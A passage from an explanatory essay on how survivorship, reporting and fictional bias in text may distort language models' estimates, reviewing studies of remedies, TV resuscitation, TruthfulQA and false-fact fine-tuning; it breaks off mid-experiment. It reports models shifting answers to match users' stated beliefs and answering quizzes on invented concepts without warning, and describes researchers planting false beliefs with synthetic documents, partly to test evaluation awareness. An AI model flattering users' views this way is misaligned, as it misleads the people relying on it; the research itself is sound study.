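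Adding one sentence of good news, such as that a startup had kept several customers through repeated contracts, raised the estimates of the two models tested by 13 to 15 points. A sentence of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. Some adjustment is reasonable, since loyal customers are a good sign. But founders describing their own plans will tend to include the good news, as will people who write success stories.

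### Text or post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training. If the lean came from the text, it should already be present before post-training. At that stage, six models had positive scores and five had negative ones, ranging from −33.7 to 16.1. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from −3.1 to 12.2.

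Cho and Koshiyama infer that post-training determines the direction of the bias. They hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness more and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more. Apart from the problems with the score, the comparison is weak because most of the models were small and some of the versions without post-training often gave answers in an unusable format. Only 11% of the answers from Mistral's version could be used.

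The results are still evidence against the simple idea that every model absorbs the same inconsistency from the same kind of text. They don't show whether training on thousands of success stories makes a model overestimate the chance of success, because its probabilities could be too high and still be perfectly consistent.

### Testing advice on ventures

Models can answer differently when asked for advice than when asked for a probability. In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly the models would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six models had negative scores, meaning that their two recommendations added up to less than 100. The paper describes this as caution, but a model that weakly recommended both options could get the same score as one that warned against acting.

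A test against real outcomes would avoid these problems. Researchers could collect plans for new businesses written after a model's training data end, ask the model for each business's chance of surviving three years, and later check the company register to see whether the model gave higher chances to the businesses that survived.

As with the clinical trials, asking the model to write the plan itself would test whether it uses the base rate unprompted. If the plan's introduction warns about failure rates but the plan assumes steady growth and keeps two months of cash in reserve, those assumptions imply a much better chance of success than the warning does.

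Investment advice would be easier to check, because the returns of funds that have closed are on record. Researchers could ask a model to help plan someone's savings, without mentioning survivorship, and compare the return it assumes with the averages for surviving funds and for all funds. Those averages differ by about one percentage point a year, which is small for a single plan, so they would need to average over many plans to detect the difference.

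## Folk remedies and superstitions

Most people who take a remedy that does nothing could say so but don't, just as funds that close stop reporting their returns and founders of failed companies rarely give interviews about the failure. A useless remedy can therefore keep a good reputation even if everyone who recommends it is honest.

### An inert cure

Suppose 100 people with a stomach complaint drink a herbal tea that has no effect on it. Eighty recover within a week. Half of those who recover tell their neighbours about the tea, and so do a tenth of those who are still ill. The neighbours hear 40 stories of success and 2 of failure, so 95% of the stories favour the tea.

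If listeners knew how often people speak up after the tea seems to work and how often they do after it fails, they could work out that 80 drinkers recovered and 20 didn't. Readers can correct for unpublished null results in the same way. But listeners would still wrongly credit the tea with the 80% recovery rate if they didn't know that 80% of people recover without it. Those people have no remedy to recommend, so nobody hears about their recoveries.

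The stories would hardly change if the tea did harm. If it cut recoveries from 80 to 60, the neighbours would hear 30 stories of success and 4 of failure, so 88% of them would still be favourable.

Remedies also look effective because people tend to treat a complaint when it is at its worst. Someone whose back pain is usually about 4 out of 10 buys an ointment on the day it reaches 8, and a week later the pain is probably back near 4 even if the ointment does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it also helps to explain why outstanding companies decline after an author has picked them for a book. Even a complete record of every user's pain before and after would make a useless ointment look effective, unless it also included similar people who used nothing.

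### Reviews compared with trials

To measure how much such stories exaggerate, de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical data. Of 1,359 reviews, 587 gave both a weight change and the time it took. People on the diet in clinical trials had lost about 7 kg after six months, while reviewers reported losing about 25 kg over the same period. In the one trial with individual data available, 27% of participants had lost 10 kg or more at six months, compared with 93% of reviewers.

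Fake reviews probably don't explain the gap. Sellers would be likely to post them in bursts, such as when a new edition came out, but the gap stayed about the same size from 1996 to 2012. Dropping out may explain some of it, because a trial tries to weigh everyone who started the diet, while a person who quit after a month can't write a review of six months on it.

The researchers also read 552 reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for women trying to conceive. There is no strong evidence that these pills work. Among reviewers who had taken the pills for about one menstrual cycle, 53% reported a pregnancy. In a German study of women trying to conceive, 38% became pregnant in the first cycle. The German women should have had the higher rate, since they had learned to identify their most fertile days and the study excluded couples with fertility problems.

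In an online experiment, participants read three reviews of each of two diets and said which diet they would start. They strongly preferred a diet with typical Amazon reviews to one whose reviews the researchers had chosen and edited to match the trial results. The reviewers' enthusiasm mattered more than the weight loss they reported. When two sets of reviews were equally positive and differed only in reported weight loss, participants had no preference.

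De Barra and colleagues prove that for any treatment there could be a strictly worse one that looks better under some reporting bias, so the treatment with the best reputation may not be the best one. For example, suppose two arthritis remedies each make 60 of 100 users much better. The first gives the other 40 slight relief, and the second makes them worse. People report their results with probability 0.5 if they are much better, 0.3 if they are slightly better and 0.05 if they are worse. The first remedy gets 30 reports of great improvement and 12 of slight relief, so 71% of its reports describe great improvement. The second gets 30 reports of great improvement and 2 of harm, so its figure is 94%. The first remedy looks worse because the people it helped slightly are more likely to report than the people the second one harmed.

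Conventional medicines benefit from the same bias, according to de Barra's *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, which uses 1,675 reviews of a weight-loss drug and two cholesterol products. Users of one cholesterol product, Benecol, reported an average drop of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 in trials. Users of the other, CholestOff, reported a drop of 30, compared with 13 in trials. A shopper who went by the reviews would choose Benecol, even though the two products performed almost equally in trials.

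The reviews and the trial figures both measure change since the start of treatment, so both include regression to the mean and placebo effects. The gap between them was still three to six times as large as the products' effects compared with a placebo. People who buy medicines online may differ from trial participants in other ways, and de Barra did not choose the products systematically. The trial figures may also be too high. In Science News' *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective*, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis calls the published evidence from trials "already an amalgam of evidence-based medicine and hearsay".

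Word of mouth can also work against a treatment. A vaccinated person can tell others about a fever after the injection, but not about a case of measles they never caught. De Barra notes that negative information sometimes survives retelling better than positive information, and suggests this may help explain why some people think so badly of vaccines.

### Remedies that spread because they fail

People also learn about remedies by watching others use them. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models this mathematically. An ill person starts using a remedy, other ill people see it and copy it at a constant rate, and users sometimes give it up. They give it up faster if they are slow to recover. In the simplest version, each person falls ill once and uses the remedy only while ill.

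The average user is a visible example for a time equal to one divided by the sum of the recovery rate and the rate of giving up. Deaths are rare enough in the model to ignore here. Multiplying that time by the rate of copying gives the number of new users each user wins, and a remedy can spread if that number is above one. The table below uses figures close to those in the paper. Without any remedy, the illness lasts two months, which is a recovery rate of 6 a year, and each ill user wins new users at a rate of 12 a year.

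| Remedy | Rate of recovery (per year) | Rate of giving up (per year) | New users won by each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents recovery | 0 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Prolongs the illness to three months | 4 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Does nothing | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cures in about two weeks | 24 | almost 0 | 0.5 |

Useless remedies spread best, and even remedies that prolong the illness spread. Effective remedies die out because their users recover before many people have seen them take the remedy. Remedies that prevent recovery altogether also die out, because almost everyone soon abandons them.

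The result depends on how people use the remedy. Effective treatments spread more if people keep using them after they recover, or if the illness recurs and others see cured users treating it again. The model therefore suits warts better than seasonal colds. It also assumes that people copy a remedy without considering whether it worked for others. Tanaka and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that outsiders can rarely tell whether a sick person has the same condition or would have recovered anyway. They accept that only effective remedies would spread if people preferred to copy what worked.

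The reporting bias in the Amazon reviews, by contrast, misleads people because they pay attention to reported results. Both mechanisms can operate at once, but the evidence for them is unequal. The copying model shows that useless remedies could spread through copying, but the paper does not test it on data about real remedies. For long-term conditions such as high cholesterol, de Barra thinks people are more likely to persist with treatments that seem to help.

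Much writing about remedies records what people used rather than whether it worked. An old herbal that lists a plant for toothache, or a traveller's note that villagers chew it, is evidence that people used the plant. If useless remedies stay in use longer, they may also appear more often in such texts, and a language model trained to predict them will learn how common a remedy is rather than how well it works.

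### Why divination persists

Some methods of finding the cause of an illness have also lasted for centuries without working. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) studies divination among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples in southwestern China. In one Yi procedure, a diviner stirs an egg yolk into water and reads the bubbles to decide which animal the patient's family should sacrifice. If the family has doubts, a second diviner checks the answer by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks.

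The villagers wanted accurate answers. Of 76 interviewed, 96% said some diviners were better than others. Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination or magic works, and the average answer was 64%. Only 9% said it never works. If the villagers were counting how often patients got better after a sacrifice, 64% could be a fair estimate, just as 80% is for the tea, and their mistake would be to credit the sacrifice for the recoveries.

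A simulation modelled generations of people who estimated how often a practice succeeded, without comparing it with chance. Each person started with some confidence in the practice and adjusted their estimate in response to personal experience, other people's reports and other people's behaviour. The practice succeeded 10% of the time. People who started with little confidence in it ended up estimating 11% on average, while those who started with the most confidence estimated 34%. Experience did not remove this confidence over the generations, because each new generation started with it. Hiding some of the failures raised the estimates further.

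Behaviour can also mislead observers about what people believe. In the simulations a success is worth five times the cost of consulting the diviner, so consulting is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of success above 20%. Neighbours who see a sceptic pay for a consultation that the sceptic expects to fail may take the sceptic for a believer and become more confident themselves.

Believers also explain failures. Villagers pointed out to Hong and Henrich that doctors get diagnoses wrong too. In *Understanding Interpretations of and Responses to Childhood Fever*, a study of childhood illness in Malawi, people said that a healer might fail to cure an illness caused by witchcraft because he was a fake or because the spirits had decided that the child would not recover. Someone who expects failures whether or not healing works will assign a failure a likelihood ratio close to 1.

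Diviners may still pay attention to results. *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (Hong and Henrich, 2025), a follow-up on the Nuosu branch of the Yi, examines how diviners evaluate outcomes and refine their methods over time. But even careful refinement won't produce a working method if nobody records what happens to patients whose families sacrificed nothing.

### When the untreated patients are included

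Psychologists use a task called contingency judgement to test whether people can recognise a useless remedy when they have a record of who took it and who recovered. Participants see the patients one at a time. In a typical case, 40 of 100 patients who took the pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who did not take it. Participants then rate the pill's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer is 0. People often give a higher rating, an error that psychologists call the illusion of causality.

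Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave language models 1,000 medical cases of this kind, each a written list of 20 to 100 patients. The prompt asked the model to act as a doctor or medical researcher judging an unproven treatment. They ran each case ten times, and the table shows the results.

| Model | Average rating (0 to 100) | Share of ratings that were 0 |
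|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Folklore about particular remedies cannot explain these ratings, because the models rated treatments with invented names, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", at least as highly as familiar ones, such as paracetamol for fever. For the familiar drugs, a rating above zero might reflect real knowledge. For the invented ones, the models may have relied on a more general expectation, learned from texts, that medicines usually work, or they may have failed to compare the two recovery rates.

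Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also avoid the ends of a rating scale. Since 0 was the only correct answer, this habit would count as an illusion, though it could explain a rating of 10 more easily than one of 75. The researchers did not run the task with people, so it is unknown whether the models did worse than humans. The researchers also did not ask the models to reason step by step. A model that counted the recoveries in each group before answering would find that the rates were equal, and current models, which are much stronger, may well do this. The test is easier than real life in one respect, because the list includes the untreated patients whom the neighbours' stories leave out.

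### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known early test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief, on subjects from health and law to superstition. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437, then used what they had learned to write another 380.

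The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model output that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest output that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models learned their training text better and so repeated more of its errors. Their choice of questions could have produced the same pattern, since they had dropped the ones that the largest GPT-3 got right. But larger models also did worse in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family that the researchers had not used to choose questions. On control questions that had the same form but did not involve misconceptions, larger models did better. Both findings favour the imitation explanation.

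The scoring also helped small models, because an answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment" passed, and so did the remark about reflecting light, which was true but useless. 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

These models were mostly plain text predictors. Lin and colleagues expected that fine-tuning for something other than imitation would help more than making models larger, and they report that several newer systems did better, though still far worse than the person. One was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had been trained further on human ratings. The benchmark's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model's high score could partly result from having been trained on them.

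### Fifty psychological myths

Newer models did much better on the psychological myths in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*. Koopman and Zuccon asked the models whether each of 50 myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, was true or false. With neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model endorsed 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22% and GPT-4o endorsed 24%. The figures for people, from a 2024 study, were 63% and 51%.

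The models' answers depended on what the user seemed to think. They generally endorsed the most myths when the statement began "I truly believe" and the fewest when it began "I'm very sceptical of". Koopman and Zuccon also had a model write short passages defending and refuting each myth, and supplied one as background information when asking for a verdict. Given the defending passages, Llama 3.3 endorsed 65% of the myths, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. Given the refuting passages, only GPT-4o endorsed any.

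A low score on this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer to all 50 items is "false" and a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Models do sometimes reject sound claims. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested models on 454 short cases that included both sound and flawed claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims about associations, the simplest level. Models also abandoned many correct rejections when a user pushed back. Mixing true but surprising psychological findings into the list of myths would show whether a model can tell them apart.

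Some of the items are also debatable. One of the 50 myths is that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people, and "true" is a defensible answer to it. A model that endorses 8% of the myths has endorsed four, so a few debatable items could account for much of its score.

### Beliefs that nobody has refuted in writing

Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have scored well on the myths because their training text contained more pages refuting these myths than supporting them. If so, the scores don't show that language models have learned to recognize false folk beliefs. The 50 myths come from a book written to debunk them. TruthfulQA has a similar limitation, because each question came with a source, such as a Wikipedia article, that supported the true answer. Both tests therefore consist of beliefs that someone had already corrected in print.

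Many local beliefs have no page correcting them. Few people outside Sichuan have heard of reading bubbles in egg yolk, and a remedy known in a single district may appear in print only in an anthropologist's description or a seller's advertisement. A model may still reject egg-yolk reading because it resembles other kinds of divination that sceptics have written about. That inference would be reasonable, and more useful than a memorised correction.

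The inference is much less reliable for plants and other substances, because some traditional remedies work. de Barra and colleagues point out that artemisinin, an important malaria drug, comes from ancient Chinese medicine, and that Yoruba healers in West Africa used smallpox scabs to cause a mild infection that left people immune. A model that dismissed every unfamiliar remedy would dismiss these too. Tanaka and colleagues report that the Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines because the products were unsafe or ineffective, but registration does not prove that the rest work.

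A fair test would use remedies that few people have written about and whose effects researchers have since measured in trials. It would include some that turned out to work and ask the questions in the languages of the people who use them. The myth test used English statements, so it does not show how a model would answer questions in Yi or Chichewa. The numbers of refutations and testimonials in the training text may both differ between languages.

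Searching the web may not help with obscure remedies either. When Koopman and Zuccon gave each model the top passage from a general web collection, endorsement of myths fell for most models, from 8% to 0% for Llama 4, though it rose from 8% to 10% for Gemini. Those searches could find articles about famous myths. A search for an obscure fertility herb may return mainly customer reviews, and a model that summarised them accurately would still exaggerate the chance of conceiving, as the Amazon reviews of fertility pills did.

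The wording of the question also matters more for local remedies than for well-known myths. People who ask about a local remedy have often grown up hearing that it works, and may say so. In the myth test, a user's stated belief made the models more likely to agree, even though the refutations were famous. If nobody has published a test of a remedy, the training text contains little that a model could use to disagree.

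## Fiction and the causal rules it teaches

There may be no accurate page about an obscure remedy, but registries record what happened to hundreds of thousands of cardiac arrest patients. Yet many people learn about resuscitation from television dramas, in which writers choose whether the patient survives.

### Resuscitation on television

Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television*, watched one season each of the hospital dramas *ER* and *Chicago Hope*, and 50 episodes of *Rescue 911*, which re-enacted real rescues. They counted 60 uses of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency treatment for a stopped heart. Forty-six of the 60 patients (77%) survived the arrest itself, though the article's abstract gives 75%. Medical studies at the time had reported survival rates of at most 40%.

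Forty of the television patients (67%) appeared to leave hospital alive. Studies of real patients had found survival rates of 2% to 30% for cardiac arrests outside hospital and 6.5% to 15% for arrests inside. The television figure is uncertain because 18 of the 40 were *ER* patients whom the series did not follow up. Diem and colleagues assumed that they lived because the staff treated the rescue as a success.

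All 18 patients on *Rescue 911* survived. The show told true stories, but its producers had chosen successful rescues, so this result reflects survivorship bias rather than the effect of fiction. In the two fictional dramas, 28 of 42 patients (67%) survived cardiac arrest.

Television patients also differed from real ones. Of the 60, 65% were children, teenagers or young adults, and only 28% needed resuscitation because of a heart problem, compared with 75% to 95% in reality. *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* (Bitter, Patel and Hinyard, 2021) reduced this problem by separating medical causes from injuries in 106 resuscitations from three American dramas between 2015 and 2017. Of the characters with a medical cause, 32% survived in good neurological condition, compared with 6.9% of real patients. After injuries, the figures were 29% and 3.2%.

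*Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in “The Pitt”* (Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) analyses a recent drama that critics have praised for its realism. It also collects earlier counts and registry figures, most of which appear in this table.

| Source | Arrests | Heart restarted | Left hospital alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ER*, *Chicago Hope*, *Rescue 911* | 60 | 77% | 37% shown, 67% assumed |
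| *Casualty*, *Holby City*, *Grey's Anatomy*, *ER* | 70 | 46% | not available |
| *ER* | 136 | 38% | 5% shown |
| *Star Trek* | 96 | 12% | not available |
| *Grey's Anatomy*, *House* | 46 | 70% | 50% |
| *The Pitt* | 16 | 56% | 46% of the 13 with a known outcome |
| Real patients, outside hospital, Europe | 25,171 | 33% | 8% |
| Real adult patients, in hospital, United States | 235,560 | about 70% | 22% |

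By these figures, television no longer exaggerates the chance of restarting a heart in hospital, since doctors now manage it in about 70% of cases, but it does exaggerate how many patients go home afterwards. Half the patients in *Grey's Anatomy* and *House* went home, more than twice the real share. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* reports a similar gap for arrests in hospital, where 43.3% of characters survived, compared with 17.4% of real patients. In those shows, 25 of the 26 survivors had a good neurological outcome.

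### Why plots change outcomes

Neal Baer, a doctor who wrote and produced *ER*, said its makers tried to show credible medicine but that "the show's dramatic foundation is primary". The American College of Cardiology's *EHAC Course* includes his remark and notes that television rarely shows the early symptoms of a heart attack because they are not dramatic enough.

In a hospital, a patient's chances of surviving a cardiac arrest depend on their age, the cause of the arrest, and how quickly and well people treat them. A scriptwriter can first choose the outcome the episode needs, such as a young doctor's triumph or a death that haunts her, and then choose a patient to suit. A survivor who spends a year relearning to speak would need their own storyline. Among the 60 patients in the 1996 count, only one survivor had an obvious lasting disability.

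The treatment on screen therefore has little to do with the result. In *The Pitt*, the actors did chest compressions at the correct rate in 3 of 16 scenes, and 9 of the 16 patients revived. Some errors are unavoidable because nobody can safely compress a healthy actor's chest to the recommended depth. But viewers can't learn from these scenes how good compressions affect survival.

Fiction can also make survival look too rare. In *Star Trek*, only 12% of patients revived, perhaps because the plot often required a death to show that a planet was dangerous. Whether fiction overstates or understates survival therefore depends on the kind of story.

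### Learning false facts from stories

People take in false statements from stories even when they know the stories are fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) report three experiments in which people read short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then took a general knowledge test. Readers used both the true and the false information in their answers. Reading a story more than once strengthened the effect.

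The readers knew they were using the stories. But reading a false statement also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when people who had not read the story rarely gave that answer. This is a problem for discounting, which depends on remembering where a belief came from.

Warnings do not seem to help much. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that telling students the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on those errors. Easier stories, which should have left students more attention for spotting mistakes, did not reduce it either. Having readers check for errors after every sentence reduced the effect but did not remove it. Readers still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013). Language models that rated slanted trial abstracts also improved most when they had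 to look for spin before giving a rating.

Pointing out errors in a story may backfire, as the title *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) indicates. *Inferring facts from fiction* examined stories in which readers could combine two references to deduce a third fact. It reported that correct and incorrect references both affected memory for related information, so the damage is not limited to the false statements themselves.

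These experiments used facts that the stories mention outright. Medical dramas don't state how many patients survive CPR, so viewers would have to infer the rate from the outcomes they see. The evidence that they do is weaker. Bitter and colleagues cite surveys in which members of the public put survival after CPR above 40% or 50%, and a study in which school students who watched medical dramas overestimated it. Those students may have differed from non-viewers in other ways, and Bitter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on whether patients use television dramas when making medical decisions. Beliefs about survival do affect those decisions, since older patients are less likely to choose resuscitation once they have accurate figures.

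### Telling real things from invented ones

Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a journalist's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. To avoid learning false things from these books, a model has to recognise invented people and places and also reject the false causal rules that realistic stories rely on. A model that recognises the invented people and places could still accept a rule such as "a blow to the head is harmless", because the rule contains no invented name.

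Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measure how well models recognise invented names. They ask a model a question such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?", start its answer with "It is", and record the probabilities that the next word is "real" or "fictional". The score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of "real" divided by the sum of the two. They average it over three wordings of the question and three system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

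The test pairs 24 famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner*, with real things of the same type. Another 24 pairs use names the researchers made up, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. The pairing prevents a model from scoring well by, for example, treating every company as real.

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether teaching a model one false fact would damage its sense of what exists. Safety researchers sometimes teach models false facts, for instance to see how a model behaves when it doesn't believe that it is being tested. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They trained another copy on documents about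 roughly a thousand facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt before each document.

| Model | Famous fiction | Its real counterparts | Made-up names | Their real counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.008 | 0.946 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.063 | 0.988 | 0.343 | 0.963 |
| Trained with each fact stated in the prompt | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.116 | 0.958 |

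The original model separated real things from famous fiction almost perfectly. Training on one false fact barely affected this, but raised the average score of made-up names the model had never seen from 0.008 to 0.343. The models still accepted real things but became more likely to accept unfamiliar ones, perhaps because they had just been trained on thousands of documents that confidently described something their earlier training contradicted.

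The damage was smaller when the prompt stated the fact. The model may have associated each document's content with that notice instead of with the world. But it also trained on ordinary questions answered by the original model, which would help preserve its earlier behaviour, so the notice may not be the only reason the damage was smaller.

Familiar fiction disturbs models' beliefs about the world less than statements containing made-up words do. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, showed 21 open models 100 statements and then asked whether a separate, true statement was true, false or neither. The models generally kept more of their correct beliefs when the 100 statements came from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") than when they used made-up words ("The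 city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). With the made-up words, models often abandoned more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Models are trained on many pages about SpongeBob SquarePants, which identify Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon, but they have no such information about Norminsk.

Models can recognise an invention and still fail to act on it. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had 13 models of that period write textbook-style paragraphs about concepts they had made up, then multiple-choice questions about those concepts. Other models, which had not seen the paragraphs, chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, models often recognised that it did not. They were much less likely to choose an added fifth option saying that the concept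 did not exist. The quiz format encourages an answer, so choosing one doesn't prove that a model believed in the concept, but a user who read only the answer would have had no warning that the concept was invented.

### What novels add to a model

Leaving novels out of the training data may not be a simple way to avoid their errors. Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, an early and small language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels from a self-publishing site.

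On Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen, the Wikipedia-only model guessed 65% of hidden words correctly and the model trained on novels guessed 63%. On unseen novels, the Wikipedia-only model guessed 54% and the model trained on novels guessed 66%. On those novels, the model trained on novels gave the right word about twice the probability that the Wikipedia-only model did, averaged on a logarithmic scale (a gain of about one bit per word).

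The model trained on novels was consistently better at a couple of dozen words, even on Wikipedia. Many were pronouns ("you", "she", "him", "them"). Others were about speech ("say", "asks"), thought ("know", "want") and possibility ("could", "would", "something"). A few, such as "scorer" and the euro sign, have no obvious connection to fiction. The model was worse at some first names, including "michelle" and "ronnie". Roland and So conclude that it learned from novels to keep track of people through a text and to represent what they want and might do.

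Roland and So also looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most, keeping one passage from each of fifty authors. Nearly all of them came from a turning point in the story, such as a reunion at a hospital bedside after a car accident. Plots are also most likely to depart from what would really happen at these moments. But the measure shows only that the model had learned to predict the words of such scenes. Roland and So did not ask either model about causes, so their experiment cannot show whether removing novels would remove false causal rules. It does suggest that the model would lose some of its skill with people and conversation.

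### Do the signs of fiction help?

Fiction should arguably be the easiest distortion to discount, because a novel is usually recognizable as fiction, whereas a biased selection of drug trials looks the same on the page as an unbiased one. The literary theorist Ann Banfield called the grammatical features that set fiction apart "signposts". In BERT's results, the Wikipedia-only model did much worse on novels than on articles, which shows that the two kinds of text differ greatly. To predict the next word well, a model has to detect which kind of text it is processing. It could then learn that guards in thrillers wake up with sore necks without learning the same about guards in general.

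The results for Hogwarts and Bikini Bottom support this argument, but thousands of pages also describe those places as fictional. A false rule is often repeated without any sign that somebody invented it. An encyclopedia's summary of a film may state, in the same tone as its article on a battle, that the thieves knock out a guard and escape. Someone on a forum may repeat a first-aid tip from a drama without saying where they saw it, and a journalist may quote a line from a film as if it were common knowledge.

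Sutradhar and Roger's training documents are an extreme version of this. An editing step removed hedges, placeholders and any allusion to the truth, and models trained on the documents became much worse at rejecting made-up names. Each model was trained on 10,000 documents asserting the same claim, so the findings do not show how many ordinary retellings would have a similar effect.

Realistic drama poses a different problem, because much of it is accurate. Diem, the 1996 study's lead author, said in a statement from Duke Health that such shows "blur the line between fact and fiction". In *The Pitt*, the staff checked for a pulse whenever the scene showed that step, never shocked a patient whose heart had no electrical activity, and chose drugs that suited the heart rhythm. Dismissing the whole series as fiction would mean losing this accurate information. A better rule is to trust a realistic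 drama more on procedures, which its makers can check with a doctor, than on outcomes, which they choose for the plot.

A language model can't judge from style alone whether a story is true. *Rescue 911* told true stories with music, suspense and miraculous recoveries, so a model that treated everything dramatic as invented would wrongly reject them. A model that recognised them as true would still overestimate survival unless it allowed for how the producers had picked them.

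The experiments with human readers point to another weakness in the argument. Students who knew they were reading stories, and had been told that the stories contained errors, still gave the errors as answers. Recognising fiction did not prevent these mistakes, and it may not prevent them in a model that has to use the information later, in a task that doesn't mention the story.

### Testing a rule that has no name

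None of these tests measures whether a model rejects a causal rule that many realistic stories share. Dies and colleagues come closest, because some of their statements say that a medicine treats a disease, but names like "Xenovirus Takis-B" reveal which ones are fictional. A story in which a blow to the head leaves a guard unconscious for ten minutes but otherwise unharmed has no such clue, because it involves only ordinary people and objects. In reality, someone unconscious for that long may have a serious brain injury.

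A thousand films in which a character is knocked out and wakes up unharmed are no better evidence than one, but they give a model many more examples to imitate. The model would probably answer correctly if asked directly, as with wet hair and colds, so a test should instead give it a practical task, such as writing instructions for a security company on what to do when a colleague has been knocked out and says he feels fine. If the instructions let him finish his shift, that would show the model had learned the rule from fiction.

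Resuscitation would allow a more precise test, because the real survival rates are known. Researchers could ask a model to help an 85-year-old woman with advanced cancer decide whether she wants CPR, a case that Diem and colleagues used as an illustration. They could then compare the chance of survival implied by the advice with hospital records of similar patients and with the 46% to 50% survival rate in recent dramas. Varying the patient's age and illness would show whether the model's advice follows the real differences between patients. As with the psychological myths, the test should also include true items, such as how to check for a pulse.

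The right answer also depends on what the user wants. Someone writing a comedy about burglars may want a guard who is knocked out to wake up with only a sore neck, and a model that insisted on a brain scan would be unhelpful. But if the user then mentions that the scene is based on what happened to his brother last night, the model should recommend a scan.

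## Teaching a model which sources to trust

An encyclopedia and a rumour forum can make opposite claims about the same herbal tea in equally plain sentences. A sensible reader trusts the encyclopedia more. Pretraining does not directly teach a model to do this, because it trains the model to predict the next word of every document, whether or not the document is right.

Suppose 90% of the sentences about whether the tea cures stomach ache come from the forum and 10% from the encyclopedia. The forum affirms the cure in 80% of its sentences, and the encyclopedia in 5%. A model that cannot tell the two sources apart does best by giving "cures" a probability of 72.5% everywhere (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05). A model that recognises the source can predict 80% on the forum and 5% in the encyclopedia, which lowers its average prediction error on that word from 0.85 to 0.68 bits. Training therefore rewards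 the model for learning which source makes which claim, but not for trusting the encyclopedia over the forum, because a model that imitates both sources perfectly cannot lower its error on these sentences any further.

The reason for a model to prefer one source over another has to come from other text. If clinic notes and pharmacists' leaflets elsewhere in the training data agree with the encyclopedia's account, a model that uses that account will predict those notes and leaflets better.

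### An experiment with random labels

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first circulated in 2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns which sources are reliable from ordinary training. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each person covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality.

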